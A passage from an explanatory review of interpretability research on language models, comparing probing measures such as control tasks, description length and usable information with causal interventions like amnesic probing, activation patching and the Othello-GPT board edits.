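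The online code accounts for this indirectly. Alice sends the first few labels without a probe. She and Bob each train the same probe on those labels, use it to code the next batch, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. In an invented example with 16 labels and four possible tags, each label takes 2 bits without a probe.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|---|
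| 1 to 4 | nothing | p = 0.25, 8 bits | p = 0.25, 8 bits |
| 5 to 8 | 4 labels | p = 0.5, 4 bits | p = 0.25, 8 bits |
| 9 to 16 | 8 labels | p = 0.84, 2 bits | p = 0.5, 8 bits |
| Total | | 14 bits | 24 bits |

After training on all 16 labels, the two probes might be equally accurate. The random tags still take 10 more bits to encode, because a probe could learn some of the pattern in the real tags from four examples but nothing about the random ones.

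Voita and Titov's other method, the variational code, has Alice send the probe itself:

total length = bits for the probe's weights + bits for the labels, given the probe

Weights whose exact values matter little take few bits to encode, and training removes units that add more bits to the message than they save. A simple rule therefore gives a short message. Together, the two codes account for the amount of training data and the size of the probe, which earlier researchers had adjusted by hand.

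They tried both codes on Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using MLP probes with two hidden layers. The table gives the variational results, and the online code produced the same order. Layer 0 is ELMo's word vectors before the model adds any context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Code length in kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 |
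| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 |

On layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. That makes sense, since a fixed word vector identifies the word but not its role in the sentence. The random tags still took 64% more bits to encode because they needed a larger probe. On layer 1, the trained probe for real tags kept 55 units in its first hidden layer and 35 in its second, out of 1,000 each, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

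Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on layer 0. Eight were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but all ten gave the real tags a shorter code. Changing the random seed could reverse the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2, while their code lengths stayed well apart.

Researchers who measure description length still need to compare against an untrained network, because random weights can also shorten the code. On a different part-of-speech dataset, the variational code took 483 kilobits with ELMo's word vectors, 209 with its trained first layer, and 273 when random weights replaced everything above the word vectors. The random network therefore achieved about three quarters of the trained layer's saving over the word vectors, or a little over 60% with the online code. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied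 Explanations* (2026) still cites the method as a solution to the problem of reading too much into a probe's accuracy.

### Information that a limited probe can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) challenged the assumption behind the awkward result about BERT, which is that the observer has unlimited computing power. Ordinary mutual information makes this assumption. By that measure, intercepted coded messages contain as much information about an enemy's plans as the decoded text, because an unlimited observer could break the code. But a reader who can't break the code can't learn the plans from the messages.

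Their definition builds in the observer's limits. One first chooses a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is then the lowest average cost that any member of V can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = the minimum, over predictors f in V, of the average of −log₂ f(y | x)

and the usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that X brings:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

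If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. The four words from the introduction to MLP probes show how much the choice of V can matter. The nouns were at (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the verbs at (0, 2) and (2, 0). If the four words are equally likely, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the class. No linear probe can get its average log loss below 1 bit, so the usable information is zero for linear probes, but it is 1 bit for MLP probes. If the model's next layer computes the distance between the two coordinates, which is 0 for the nouns and 2 for the verbs, a linear probe on that layer can use the whole bit, even though the mutual information is 1 bit at both layers.

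Usable information can therefore grow from layer to layer. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the theory to testing datasets, says that processing only makes existing information easier to use. This milder reading is close to Alain and Bengio's and seems more accurate.

This theory gives researchers a reason to limit a probe, because the limit is part of the question, such as how much of a property a linear rule can extract. Pimentel and colleagues had treated such a limit as a source of error. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) used the theory to answer them. If every sentence had its own serial number, those numbers would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representations do, but nobody would call the two equally useful. Pimentel and colleagues had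 inferred from the inequality that probing might not make sense, whereas Hewitt and colleagues inferred that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing".

Choosing V then means making a hypothesis about how a model encodes something. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe was already such a hypothesis. But the theory provides no rule for choosing V, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoided recommending one. Researchers still disagree about simple and complex probes, although they now have to state their assumptions.

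Usable information also doesn't account for how many examples a probe needs, whereas description length does. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) redefined information as how much a learner could extract after seeing a given number of labelled examples. They conceded that the 2020 analysis had covered only the limiting case of unlimited data, where there is no point in using a pretrained model. With very few examples, a learner given BERT's activations predicted worse than one that ignored the input and used only the overall frequency of each label, because it overfitted to the activations' many dimensions. So within a year or so of the original paper, Pimentel and Cotterell, who had both worked on it, were also measuring ease of extraction. Usable information is still used, for example in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity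 via Usable Information* (2026), which is about how to compare representations.

Hewitt and colleagues also returned to ELMo's layers. Their method, conditional probing, trains one probe on the word vector alone and another on the word vector together with the activation, then subtracts the first score from the second. The difference measures only what the activation adds, so a layer isn't penalized for retaining less information about the word's identity. In a plain comparison with linear probes and a set of 17 tags, the first layer scored 0.20 bits above the word vector and the second 0.16. Conditional probing raised these figures to 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the gap between the layers had come from the second layer retaining less information about the word's identity, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected, but the first layer still scored slightly higher.

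| Measure of part-of-speech information | First layer | Second layer | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 97.2% | 96.6% | first |
| Selectivity, linear probe (Hewitt and Liang) | 26.0 | 31.4 | second |
| Code length, shorter is better (Voita and Titov) | 85 kilobits | 103 kilobits | first |
| Usable information beyond the word vector (Hewitt and colleagues) | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits | first |

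Selectivity gives a different result from the other measures, and conditional probing most directly answers the question Hewitt and Liang raised. Their criticism of the plain accuracy comparison was sound, but the reversed ranking probably resulted from how selectivity treats word identity.

### Whether the controls agree with each other

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to settle the dispute between control tasks and control functions. They rearranged Pimentel's own equations to give

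cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

H(T) is fixed, so a probe's loss can be low because the activations are informative or because the probe fits the true probabilities closely. This restores the distinction between a model that encodes a property and a probe that has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues had called that distinction a false dichotomy. Zhu and Rudzicz then showed that both control methods subtract one loss from another. If one measures selectivity by cross-entropy instead of accuracy, the error in each method is a difference between two KL terms. With ideal randomisation, the two errors differ only by terms that don't depend on the activations.

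Zhu and Rudzicz also trained probes on multilingual BERT in more than 10,000 configurations and ranked them by each criterion. In the preprint, the rank correlation between the criteria, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French. They still report that the results "highly agree", because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gave similarly weak correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. Belinkov's review repeats the claim that the criteria are almost equivalent in theory and in practice. The experiment instead suggests that the choice of criterion can matter a good deal when picking a probe, and that the choice between accuracy and cross-entropy can matter as much.

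The derivation also has a weak point in its assumption that the control labels are independent of the activations. The researcher assigns each word a label at random, but the word then keeps that label, and activations carry a lot of information about which word they belong to.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran into this problem in *Probing via Prompting*, where they tried to do without a separate probe. Their method gives the language model GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word in question, and trains only a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the text, until GPT-2 outputs the right label. They compared this with ordinary probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

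| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Random copy, real tags | Random copy, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Selectivity and the random-model baseline are both supposed to show how much a method learns by itself, but they gave opposite results for prompting. Prompting had the worst selectivity of the three methods because it learned the random tags best. It did best on the random-model baseline because, on the random copy, it barely beat always guessing the most common tag (12.6%).

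Li and colleagues used the last column to explain the contradiction. On random tags, the MLP probe's accuracy fell from 69.6% on the trained model to 45.7% on the other, and prompting's fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. If the control task measured only the probe's ability to memorise, the scores would have been about the same on both models. But a probe has to recognise a word before it can recall the word's label, and the trained model makes words easier to recognise. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers shows the same effect, with one design of linear probe scoring between 65.2% and 75.7% on the random tags, depending on the layer.

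Despite this objection, selectivity is useful for comparing probes on the same activations, where differences in control accuracy reflect the probes. Comparisons between layers or models are harder to interpret, because a change in selectivity may only mean that the word has become harder to identify from the activations.

### What a controlled score can settle

Controls can rule out particular explanations for a high score. A probe that scores 97% on real tags and 64% on random ones is unlikely to have succeeded by memorising words alone. Researchers have adopted the control task as a routine check. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) found that their MLP probe scored 96% on real tags and 63% on random ones, noted that this was in line with probes that others had accepted, and went on to their main experiments. But neither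 they nor Hewitt and Liang had a principled threshold for how much selectivity is enough.

Belinkov points out that the check is also hard to apply beyond single words. Words recur, so a probe can memorise a word's random label in training and recall it in testing, but most sentences occur only once, so the probe would have no label to recall. For sentence-level properties, Belinkov instead recommends control datasets, which alter the data used to train the model.

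Description length and usable information support comparative claims, such as that a linear rule can extract more about parts of speech from one layer than from another. Belinkov thinks the improved measures justify these comparisons, while absolute claims about the quality of a representation remain difficult. Every such comparison depends on the choice of probe. Researchers faced the same choice in later causal methods, where they had to decide how complicated a map between a model and an explanation to allow.

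None of these measures can show that the model uses the property. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which a model's predictions tended to follow properties with shorter codes, so ease of extraction may be a clue. But selectivity, gain, code length and usable information all depend only on the labels and on the activations at the layer under study. Suppose a researcher probes layer 6 of a 12-layer model and then replaces layers 7 to 12 with random weights. The model can no longer produce sensible text, so whatever layer 6 encodes about nouns and verbs is of no use to it. Yet the activations at layer 6 are unchanged, so all four scores stay the same.

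## Do models use what probes find?

To test whether models use the properties that probes find, some researchers changed a model's activations during a run and watched the output. Others changed the training data so that the property could not help with the task, then checked whether a probe could still find it. The early results seemed to conflict.

### Correcting the number of a verb

An English verb agrees in number with its subject, even when other nouns come between them. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes to predict from an LSTM language model's activations whether the main verb would be singular or plural. In the upper layer, the probes were right about 90% of the time on sentences where the model gave the correct verb form the higher probability, but only 62% of the time where it favoured the wrong form. In those sentences, their errors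 often began at the subject.

The researchers therefore intervened at the subject. They paused the model there, let the probe make its prediction, and moved the activation a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error:

h′ = h − η ∂E/∂h

Here E is the difference between the probe's prediction and the correct number, and η, set to 0.5, controls the step size. The model then processed the rest of the sentence from the altered activation.

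After the edit, accuracy on a standard test of agreement rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. On nonsense versions of the same sentences, made by swapping in random words of the same type, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. The test has 41 ordinary sentences and 369 nonsense ones, so the model got 3 more ordinary sentences right and 18 more nonsense ones. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the unedited model slightly favoured "suggest" (score −5.70) over "suggests" (−5.75). After the edit, "suggest" scored −6.44 and "suggests" −5.69, while the scores of the earlier words hardly changed.

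Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can pick up features the model uses. The samples are small, but the conclusion seems fair, because an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to push so many errors towards the correct verb.

### Properties that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, intervened on the training data instead. Their models learned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varies in these pairs, it can't help a model choose an answer. They trained sentence encoders on this set and on a random sample of the same size, then probed both for tense. They did the same, separately, for whether the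 subject was singular or plural and whether the object was.

The probes did about equally well whether or not a property had varied in training. For an encoder that averages LSTM activations, accuracy on tense was 82.8% when tense had been constant and 82.9% when it had varied, compared with 50% for guessing. Across four encoders and three properties, removing the variation never lowered accuracy by more than 2.6 points, and accuracy rose in two of the twelve comparisons.

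Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings that the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random vectors and trained on the full collection, tense accuracy for the same encoder fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A probe that seems to show what a model learned from its task may therefore be detecting information that was already in the pretrained embeddings. Even with random starting vectors, though, probes could still decode tense above chance, and about equally well whether or not tense had varied in training.

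A synthetic test without language supported the same conclusion. The task was to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. Half of the strings also had a "c" inserted at random, which was irrelevant to the task, but probes still detected it in the encoder's vectors well above chance. Encoders with fewer units kept less of this information, which suggests that a network with spare capacity may retain information the task doesn't require.

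These results show that we can't infer from a probe's accuracy alone that a model uses the information the probe finds. They don't show that an ordinary inference model ignores tense, since nobody edited such a model's activations.

### Removing a property by projection

A more direct test is to delete a property from the activations and see whether the model gets worse. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed a way to do this, originally to remove information such as gender from text classifiers. They train a linear probe with weight vector w, then remove the part of each activation that lies along w:

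P = I − wwᵀ / (wᵀw)

h′ = Ph = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Since w · h′ = 0 for every activation, the old probe now gives them all the same score. The vectors whose dot product with w is zero form the null space of w, so the method is called null-space projection.

One projection is rarely enough. The invented noun–verb probe from the introduction had w = (1, −1). For "table", at (5, 3), w · h is 2 and w · w is 2, so the projection subtracts (1, −1) and leaves (4, 4). After projection, each word's two coordinates are equal, at 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 4 for the nouns and 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4 for the verbs. A new probe that labels words "noun" below 3 and "verb" above it gets five of the eight right, which is still better than guessing. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train a new probe on the projected activations, project again, and repeat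 until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common class. In two dimensions, a second projection would move every word to (0, 0) and destroy everything else the activations contained. Real activations have hundreds of dimensions, but repeated projections can still remove other information along with the target property.

The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. In word embeddings, 35 rounds of removal cut a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 49.3%, but an MLP still predicted gender with 85% accuracy.

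Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used the method in *Amnesic Probing* to test which properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed one property at a time from the final layer's activations, passed the result to BERT's word-prediction step, and measured accuracy. Deleting many directions does damage regardless of what those directions contain, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Without any deletion, accuracy was about 94%.

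| Property removed | Directions removed, out of 768 | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Word prediction after random removal | Word prediction after removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 92.6 | 83.1 |
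| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Removing part-of-speech information hurt word prediction far more than removing random directions did. When BERT had to predict hidden words, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. Probes could also predict phrase boundaries well, but surprisingly, removing that information slightly improved word prediction when the words weren't hidden. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end. When the words were hidden, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did.

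They also reported that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction (a rank correlation of about 0.09 in magnitude, p = 0.87). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there are only six properties and the procedure removed 738 directions for one and 22 for another. Dependency labels ranked as the most important property largely because the procedure left almost nothing of the activation, and random deletion did nearly as much damage. If we count only the damage beyond that from random deletion, the rank correlation is about 0.58, but six properties are too few to establish that figure either. The phrase boundary result is better evidence than the reported correlation.

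Elazar and colleagues also removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from one layer at a time. When BERT could see the words, the largest loss, 41 points, came at layer 11 of 12. Yet probes could decode the tags with over 80% accuracy at every layer, and Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech early in BERT's pipeline, though in a larger version of the model. A model may depend on a property most at a different layer from the one where a probe finds it most easily.

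### Why the two studies disagreed

Belinkov contrasts these two intervention studies. Giulianelli and colleagues found that probes can identify features the model uses, while Elazar and colleagues found that they don't always do so. Both findings can be true, and four of the six properties in *Amnesic Probing* did seem to matter.

The experiments also differed in ways that made different results likely. Giulianelli and colleagues tested a property that English grammar ties directly to the output, using sentences designed to depend on it. Their edit had little effect on ordinary text. Elazar and colleagues tested properties less closely tied to word prediction and measured accuracy over all words, at a layer where BERT's computation is almost complete.

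The edits also differed. Giulianelli and colleagues moved the activation towards a particular value and predicted that one verb form would become more probable. Researchers who delete a property can predict only that the model will do worse, which can happen for many reasons.

### What else the projection removes

One such reason is that the probe's direction may include features other than the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the property has its own coordinates and those alone would give the probe perfect accuracy.

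Their illustration uses activations with one coordinate for profession and one for gender. Suppose a model predicts a person's profession from the sign of the first coordinate and ignores the second, and that four people have the invented activations (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 3) and (1, −3). The sign of the second coordinate gives each person's gender, so a gender probe could use that coordinate alone. But common training methods favour the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. If the probe's weights are w = (0, 1), the nearest examples are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. If w = (1, 1), the distance is √2, so training makes the gender probe use the profession coordinate too.

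Projecting out (1, 1) moves the first two people to (0, 0) and the other two to (−2, 2) and (2, −2). The first two have different professions, but the model now gives them the same prediction, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75% at best. A researcher would wrongly conclude from this drop that the model had been using gender.

To check for unintended damage, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed property's correct labels back to the model, retrained the prediction step, and tested whether accuracy recovered. It did for the 12 part-of-speech tags. But the faulty removal in this example would also pass the check, because a retrained classifier given each person's gender could separate the two people at (0, 0) and get all four professions right.

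Kumar and colleagues then tested classifiers that they had trained not to use the property, by holding it constant in the training data much as Ravichander and colleagues had. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". Null-space projection eventually reduced this classifier to random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal, even though removing an unused property should not affect accuracy. The procedure continues until a linear probe can no longer predict the property better than chance. With correlated data, a probe can predict the property from the features the classifier needs for its task, so the procedure removes those features too. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task, when accuracy first began to drop, changing the property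 in the text shifted the classifier's output probability by about 25 points, although the original classifier had ignored the property.

Using fewer projections may limit the damage. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single targeted projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of projection, and disturbed the rest of the embedding space less. But a single projection can still point in a tilted direction.

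This objection weakens the evidence that BERT uses parts of speech, which correlate with many other properties of a word. It weakens the phrase-boundary result much less, because removing too much information would normally hurt the model's performance, which didn't drop.

### Deleting one direction

Many researchers use a quicker test that deletes only the probe's direction. If accuracy barely changes, they conclude that the model does not need the property. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that this test cannot show whether the model needs the property, however much accuracy falls, because the property usually remains after the deletion.

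Suppose an activation stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first coordinate. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. If the model's later layers use the second coordinate, the model's output won't change, even though that output depends entirely on y. If they use the first, the model will fail even though y is still present in the activation.

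Jiang tested this on small four-layer networks of five designs, including transformers and LSTMs. Each network learned one of three tasks: tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of 1s (parity), tracking the order of three objects as they are rearranged, or counting how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang trained four networks for each combination of design and task, 60 in all. In each network, Jiang deleted the probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of the 60, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced the transformers' task accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe still had perfect accuracy.

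Jiang then used null-space projection to delete directions one at a time, up to 100 of 128, and compared the damage with that from deleting as many random directions. On parity and rearrangement, the networks had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance when a single direction was deleted. With repeated deletion, they lost between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and design, while random deletion removed at most 3.9%. On brackets, deleting 100 random directions was itself destructive, so the fairer comparison is at 32 directions, where transformers lost 83% to targeted deletion and 4% to random deletion.

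The exception was Mamba, a recent design, on the parity task. It lost 46% on average, with wide variation between runs. In one run, 23 deletions brought a new probe's accuracy down to 51.4%, about chance, but the network still solved the task. Perhaps it used a non-linear encoding that the deletions missed.

The experiment makes a convincing case against the shortcut, because the probed property in these tasks is the answer the network has to output, so a near-zero loss could not have meant that the network didn't need it. For the same reason, the large losses from repeated deletion are less informative than they look. Most of the parity and rearrangement tests took place at the last layer, where little computation remains, and removing the answer there should ruin the output. These losses are not evidence about whether models use intermediate properties such as parts of speech. Kumar's objection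 also applies to the corrected test, which often didn't meet its own standard. In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least some runs reached the 100-direction limit while a probe could still beat chance.

Even so, training a second probe takes very little compute. A researcher who reports that deleting a direction had no effect should at least show that the property was gone.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

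The most persuasive example of combining a probe with an intervention comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square grid. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million sequences of random legal Othello moves. Its input was only a list of squares such as "A4", with no board, colours or rules. After training, it chose an illegal next move in new games only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this. The researchers also trained the model without a quarter of all possible games, those beginning with one of the four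 possible opening moves, and its error rate on new games was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than their 27 to 29% error on an untrained network. MLP probes were wrong on as few as 1.7%, against about 26% on the untrained network. The MLP probes' much lower error on the trained network suggests that they were not just working out the board from the moves themselves.

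To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations with the same kind of gradient step that Giulianelli and colleagues had used, until the probe assigned a different state to a chosen square. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers could otherwise restore the original board from unedited activations. Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal, so they could compare the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 edits, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On another 1,000 boards that could never arise in a real game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

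This is much harder to explain away than a drop in accuracy, because random damage wouldn't make the model output the legal moves for a specific board it had never been shown. The impossible boards also help with Kumar's worry about correlated features, since the patterns of real games don't hold on them.

Li and colleagues inferred from the failure of the linear probes that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that it was not. They probed the same model using the "mine" and "yours" labels described in the introduction. The table below compares their versions of the three probes. Its last column gives the average number of errors after an edit that flips a disc, against 2.72 with no edit.

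| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy | Errors after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% | not tested |
| MLP | black, white, empty | 98.7% | 0.12 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% | 0.10 |

The model didn't need to track colours, because the same rule decides which moves are legal for either player. Some of its attention steps draw only on the current player's earlier moves and others only on the opponent's, which fits this explanation. Converting "mine" and "yours" into black and white is the criss-cross problem from the introduction, which an MLP probe can solve and a linear probe can't.

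The new labels also made the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a single vector at each layer, the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", instead of taking repeated gradient steps. To make the model treat an occupied square as empty, they added the "empty" direction, which cut the average number of errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

Both kinds of edit worked almost equally well. So the original intervention had correctly shown that the model uses the board, but it could not show how the model encodes it. The conclusion about encoding rested on the linear probe's failure, and it changed when someone thought of a better label. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and concluded in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that all of them also learn the layout of the board.

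The board representation still doesn't fully explain how Othello-GPT predicts legal moves. If the model always computed the board before the legal moves, the whole board should be decodable at an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that this order was often reversed from about the middle of the game, and more often towards the end. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so the model may be able to use a simpler rule. Yet editing the board representation in these late positions changed the predicted moves as expected, with an average of only 0.11 errors. The model seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves, and successfully editing one does not reveal the others.

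## The causal methods that followed, and where they fail

The Othello researchers used a probe to find the board state in the model's activations, then edited those activations to show that the model uses it. Other researchers wanted to gather evidence about mechanisms without starting from a probe. From 2020, they developed methods that change something inside a model and measure the effect on its output. Results from these methods became the preferred evidence for claims about how a model works.

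### The dispute over attention

While probing was under attack, so was the practice of reading attention weights as explanations. In an attention step, these weights determine how much each word position draws on the others. They are easy to display, and many researchers used them to explain predictions. For example, if a model called a film review negative and put most of its weight on "dull", they would take "dull" to be the reason. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this idea on trained text classifiers and found that, for individual inputs, very different weights often left the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that a trained model might never produce these alternative weights, and that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

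In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg called for faithful explanations and advised researchers not to judge an explanation's faithfulness by people's opinions of it, because those opinions measure plausibility. Interventions offered a test that depended on the model instead.

### Direct and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) adapted a statistical method for separating direct effects from indirect ones. If a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin, which also affects their illness, the drug has a direct effect on the illness and an indirect effect through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated a change to the input text as the drug and one part of the model as the aspirin.

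They applied this to gender bias in GPT-2. Given "The nurse said that", the model can continue with "he" or "she", and they measured the ratio y = p(he) / p(she). They then replaced "nurse" with "man" and defined three effects:

total effect = y("man") / y("nurse") − 1

direct effect = y("man", with the part held at its "nurse" value) / y("nurse") − 1

indirect effect = y("nurse", with the part set to its "man" value) / y("nurse") − 1

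With "nurse", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man", it gave them 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1, so the total effect was about 93. The total effect averaged 112 over 2,873 sentences about professions for the small GPT-2, but only 0.12 for a copy with random weights.

On sentences with ambiguous pronouns, they measured indirect effects through attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention step. Changing 10 of the small model's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. Many of the other heads reduced the effect, partly cancelling out the 10, so the match does not show that only those 10 matter.

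A probe could have shown that gender is decodable at the word "nurse", but not how much of the change in output passes through a given head. The indirect effect measures that amount, but it is a single number and does not describe what the head computes.

### Swapping part of a calculation

Geiger, Lu and colleagues developed a way to test hypotheses about what a part of a neural network computes in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). They begin with a simple algorithm that might describe the network, then match each intermediate step to a location in the network. To test a match, they run the network on one input and replace the activation at that location with the activation from another input. They call this an interchange intervention, and many later papers call it activation patching.

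Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. If the algorithm runs on the input (1, 2, 3) but uses x + y from the input (4, 5, 6), it should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The table compares this prediction with what different networks would do.

| What the location does in the network | Normal output for (1, 2, 3) | Output after the swap |
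|---|---|---|
| Holds x + y, which the network then adds to z | 6 | 12 |
| Holds x + y, but the output ignores it | 6 | 6 |
| Holds the whole sum, which becomes the output | 6 | 15 |

The middle row is the network from Potts's lecture slides for which a probe gave a misleading result. A single swap is enough to reveal the mistake. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree after every such swap, for all pairs of inputs and all intermediate steps.

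Geiger and colleagues tried this on a BERT model trained to classify the logical relation between sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". It scored 88.5% on a difficult test, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM. They suspected that BERT first computes how matching phrases are related and then combines the results. They tested this on 1,000 examples, with a million swaps for each step and location. The hypothesis never held for every pair, so they looked for the largest group of examples in which all the swaps agreed with the hypothesized algorithm. These groups were much larger for BERT than for the LSTM.

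They also trained probes at the same locations. The probes could decode the relation between the two object phrases almost everywhere, and measuring selectivity instead of accuracy made little difference. Swaps succeeded at only a few locations, most often in the fourth layer above the adjective in one of the phrases. This shows that a causal test can be much more specific than a probe. The size of the agreeing group is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because the researchers chose the group after seeing which swaps worked.

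### Tracing facts and mapping a circuit

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues used a form of patching called causal tracing to look for where a model recalls facts. They gave GPT-2 a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Next, they restored one activation at a time from the undisturbed run. If this made "Seattle" probable again, that activation was enough to recover the fact. Among the non-attention steps, those in the middle layers at the last word of the subject had the strongest effects. The researchers then changed the weights of one such step so that the model gave a different answer.

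Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to describe a whole mechanism. They studied indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", in GPT-2 small. They identified 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for this behavior. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to reduce later heads' attention to "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. A connected set of components like this is called a circuit. A probe can show that the repeated name is decodable at some position, but not which heads put the information there or which ones read it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models reuse many of the same heads in tasks with a similar structure, so the circuit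 seems to be relevant beyond this one kind of sentence.

### How a patch can mislead

Meng's edits seemed to confirm the tracing results, since changing the weights at the layers tracing had identified changed the model's answer. Hase and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by editing many facts at different layers. Success at a layer was almost unrelated to the tracing effect there, and edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little effect. The choice of layer predicted success much better than the tracing effect did. The tracing measurements could still be right, because tracing finds activations that are enough to restore an answer, while editing finds weights that can override one, and a model may allow an override in many places. But the successful edits are no longer evidence that tracing had found where the model stores a fact.

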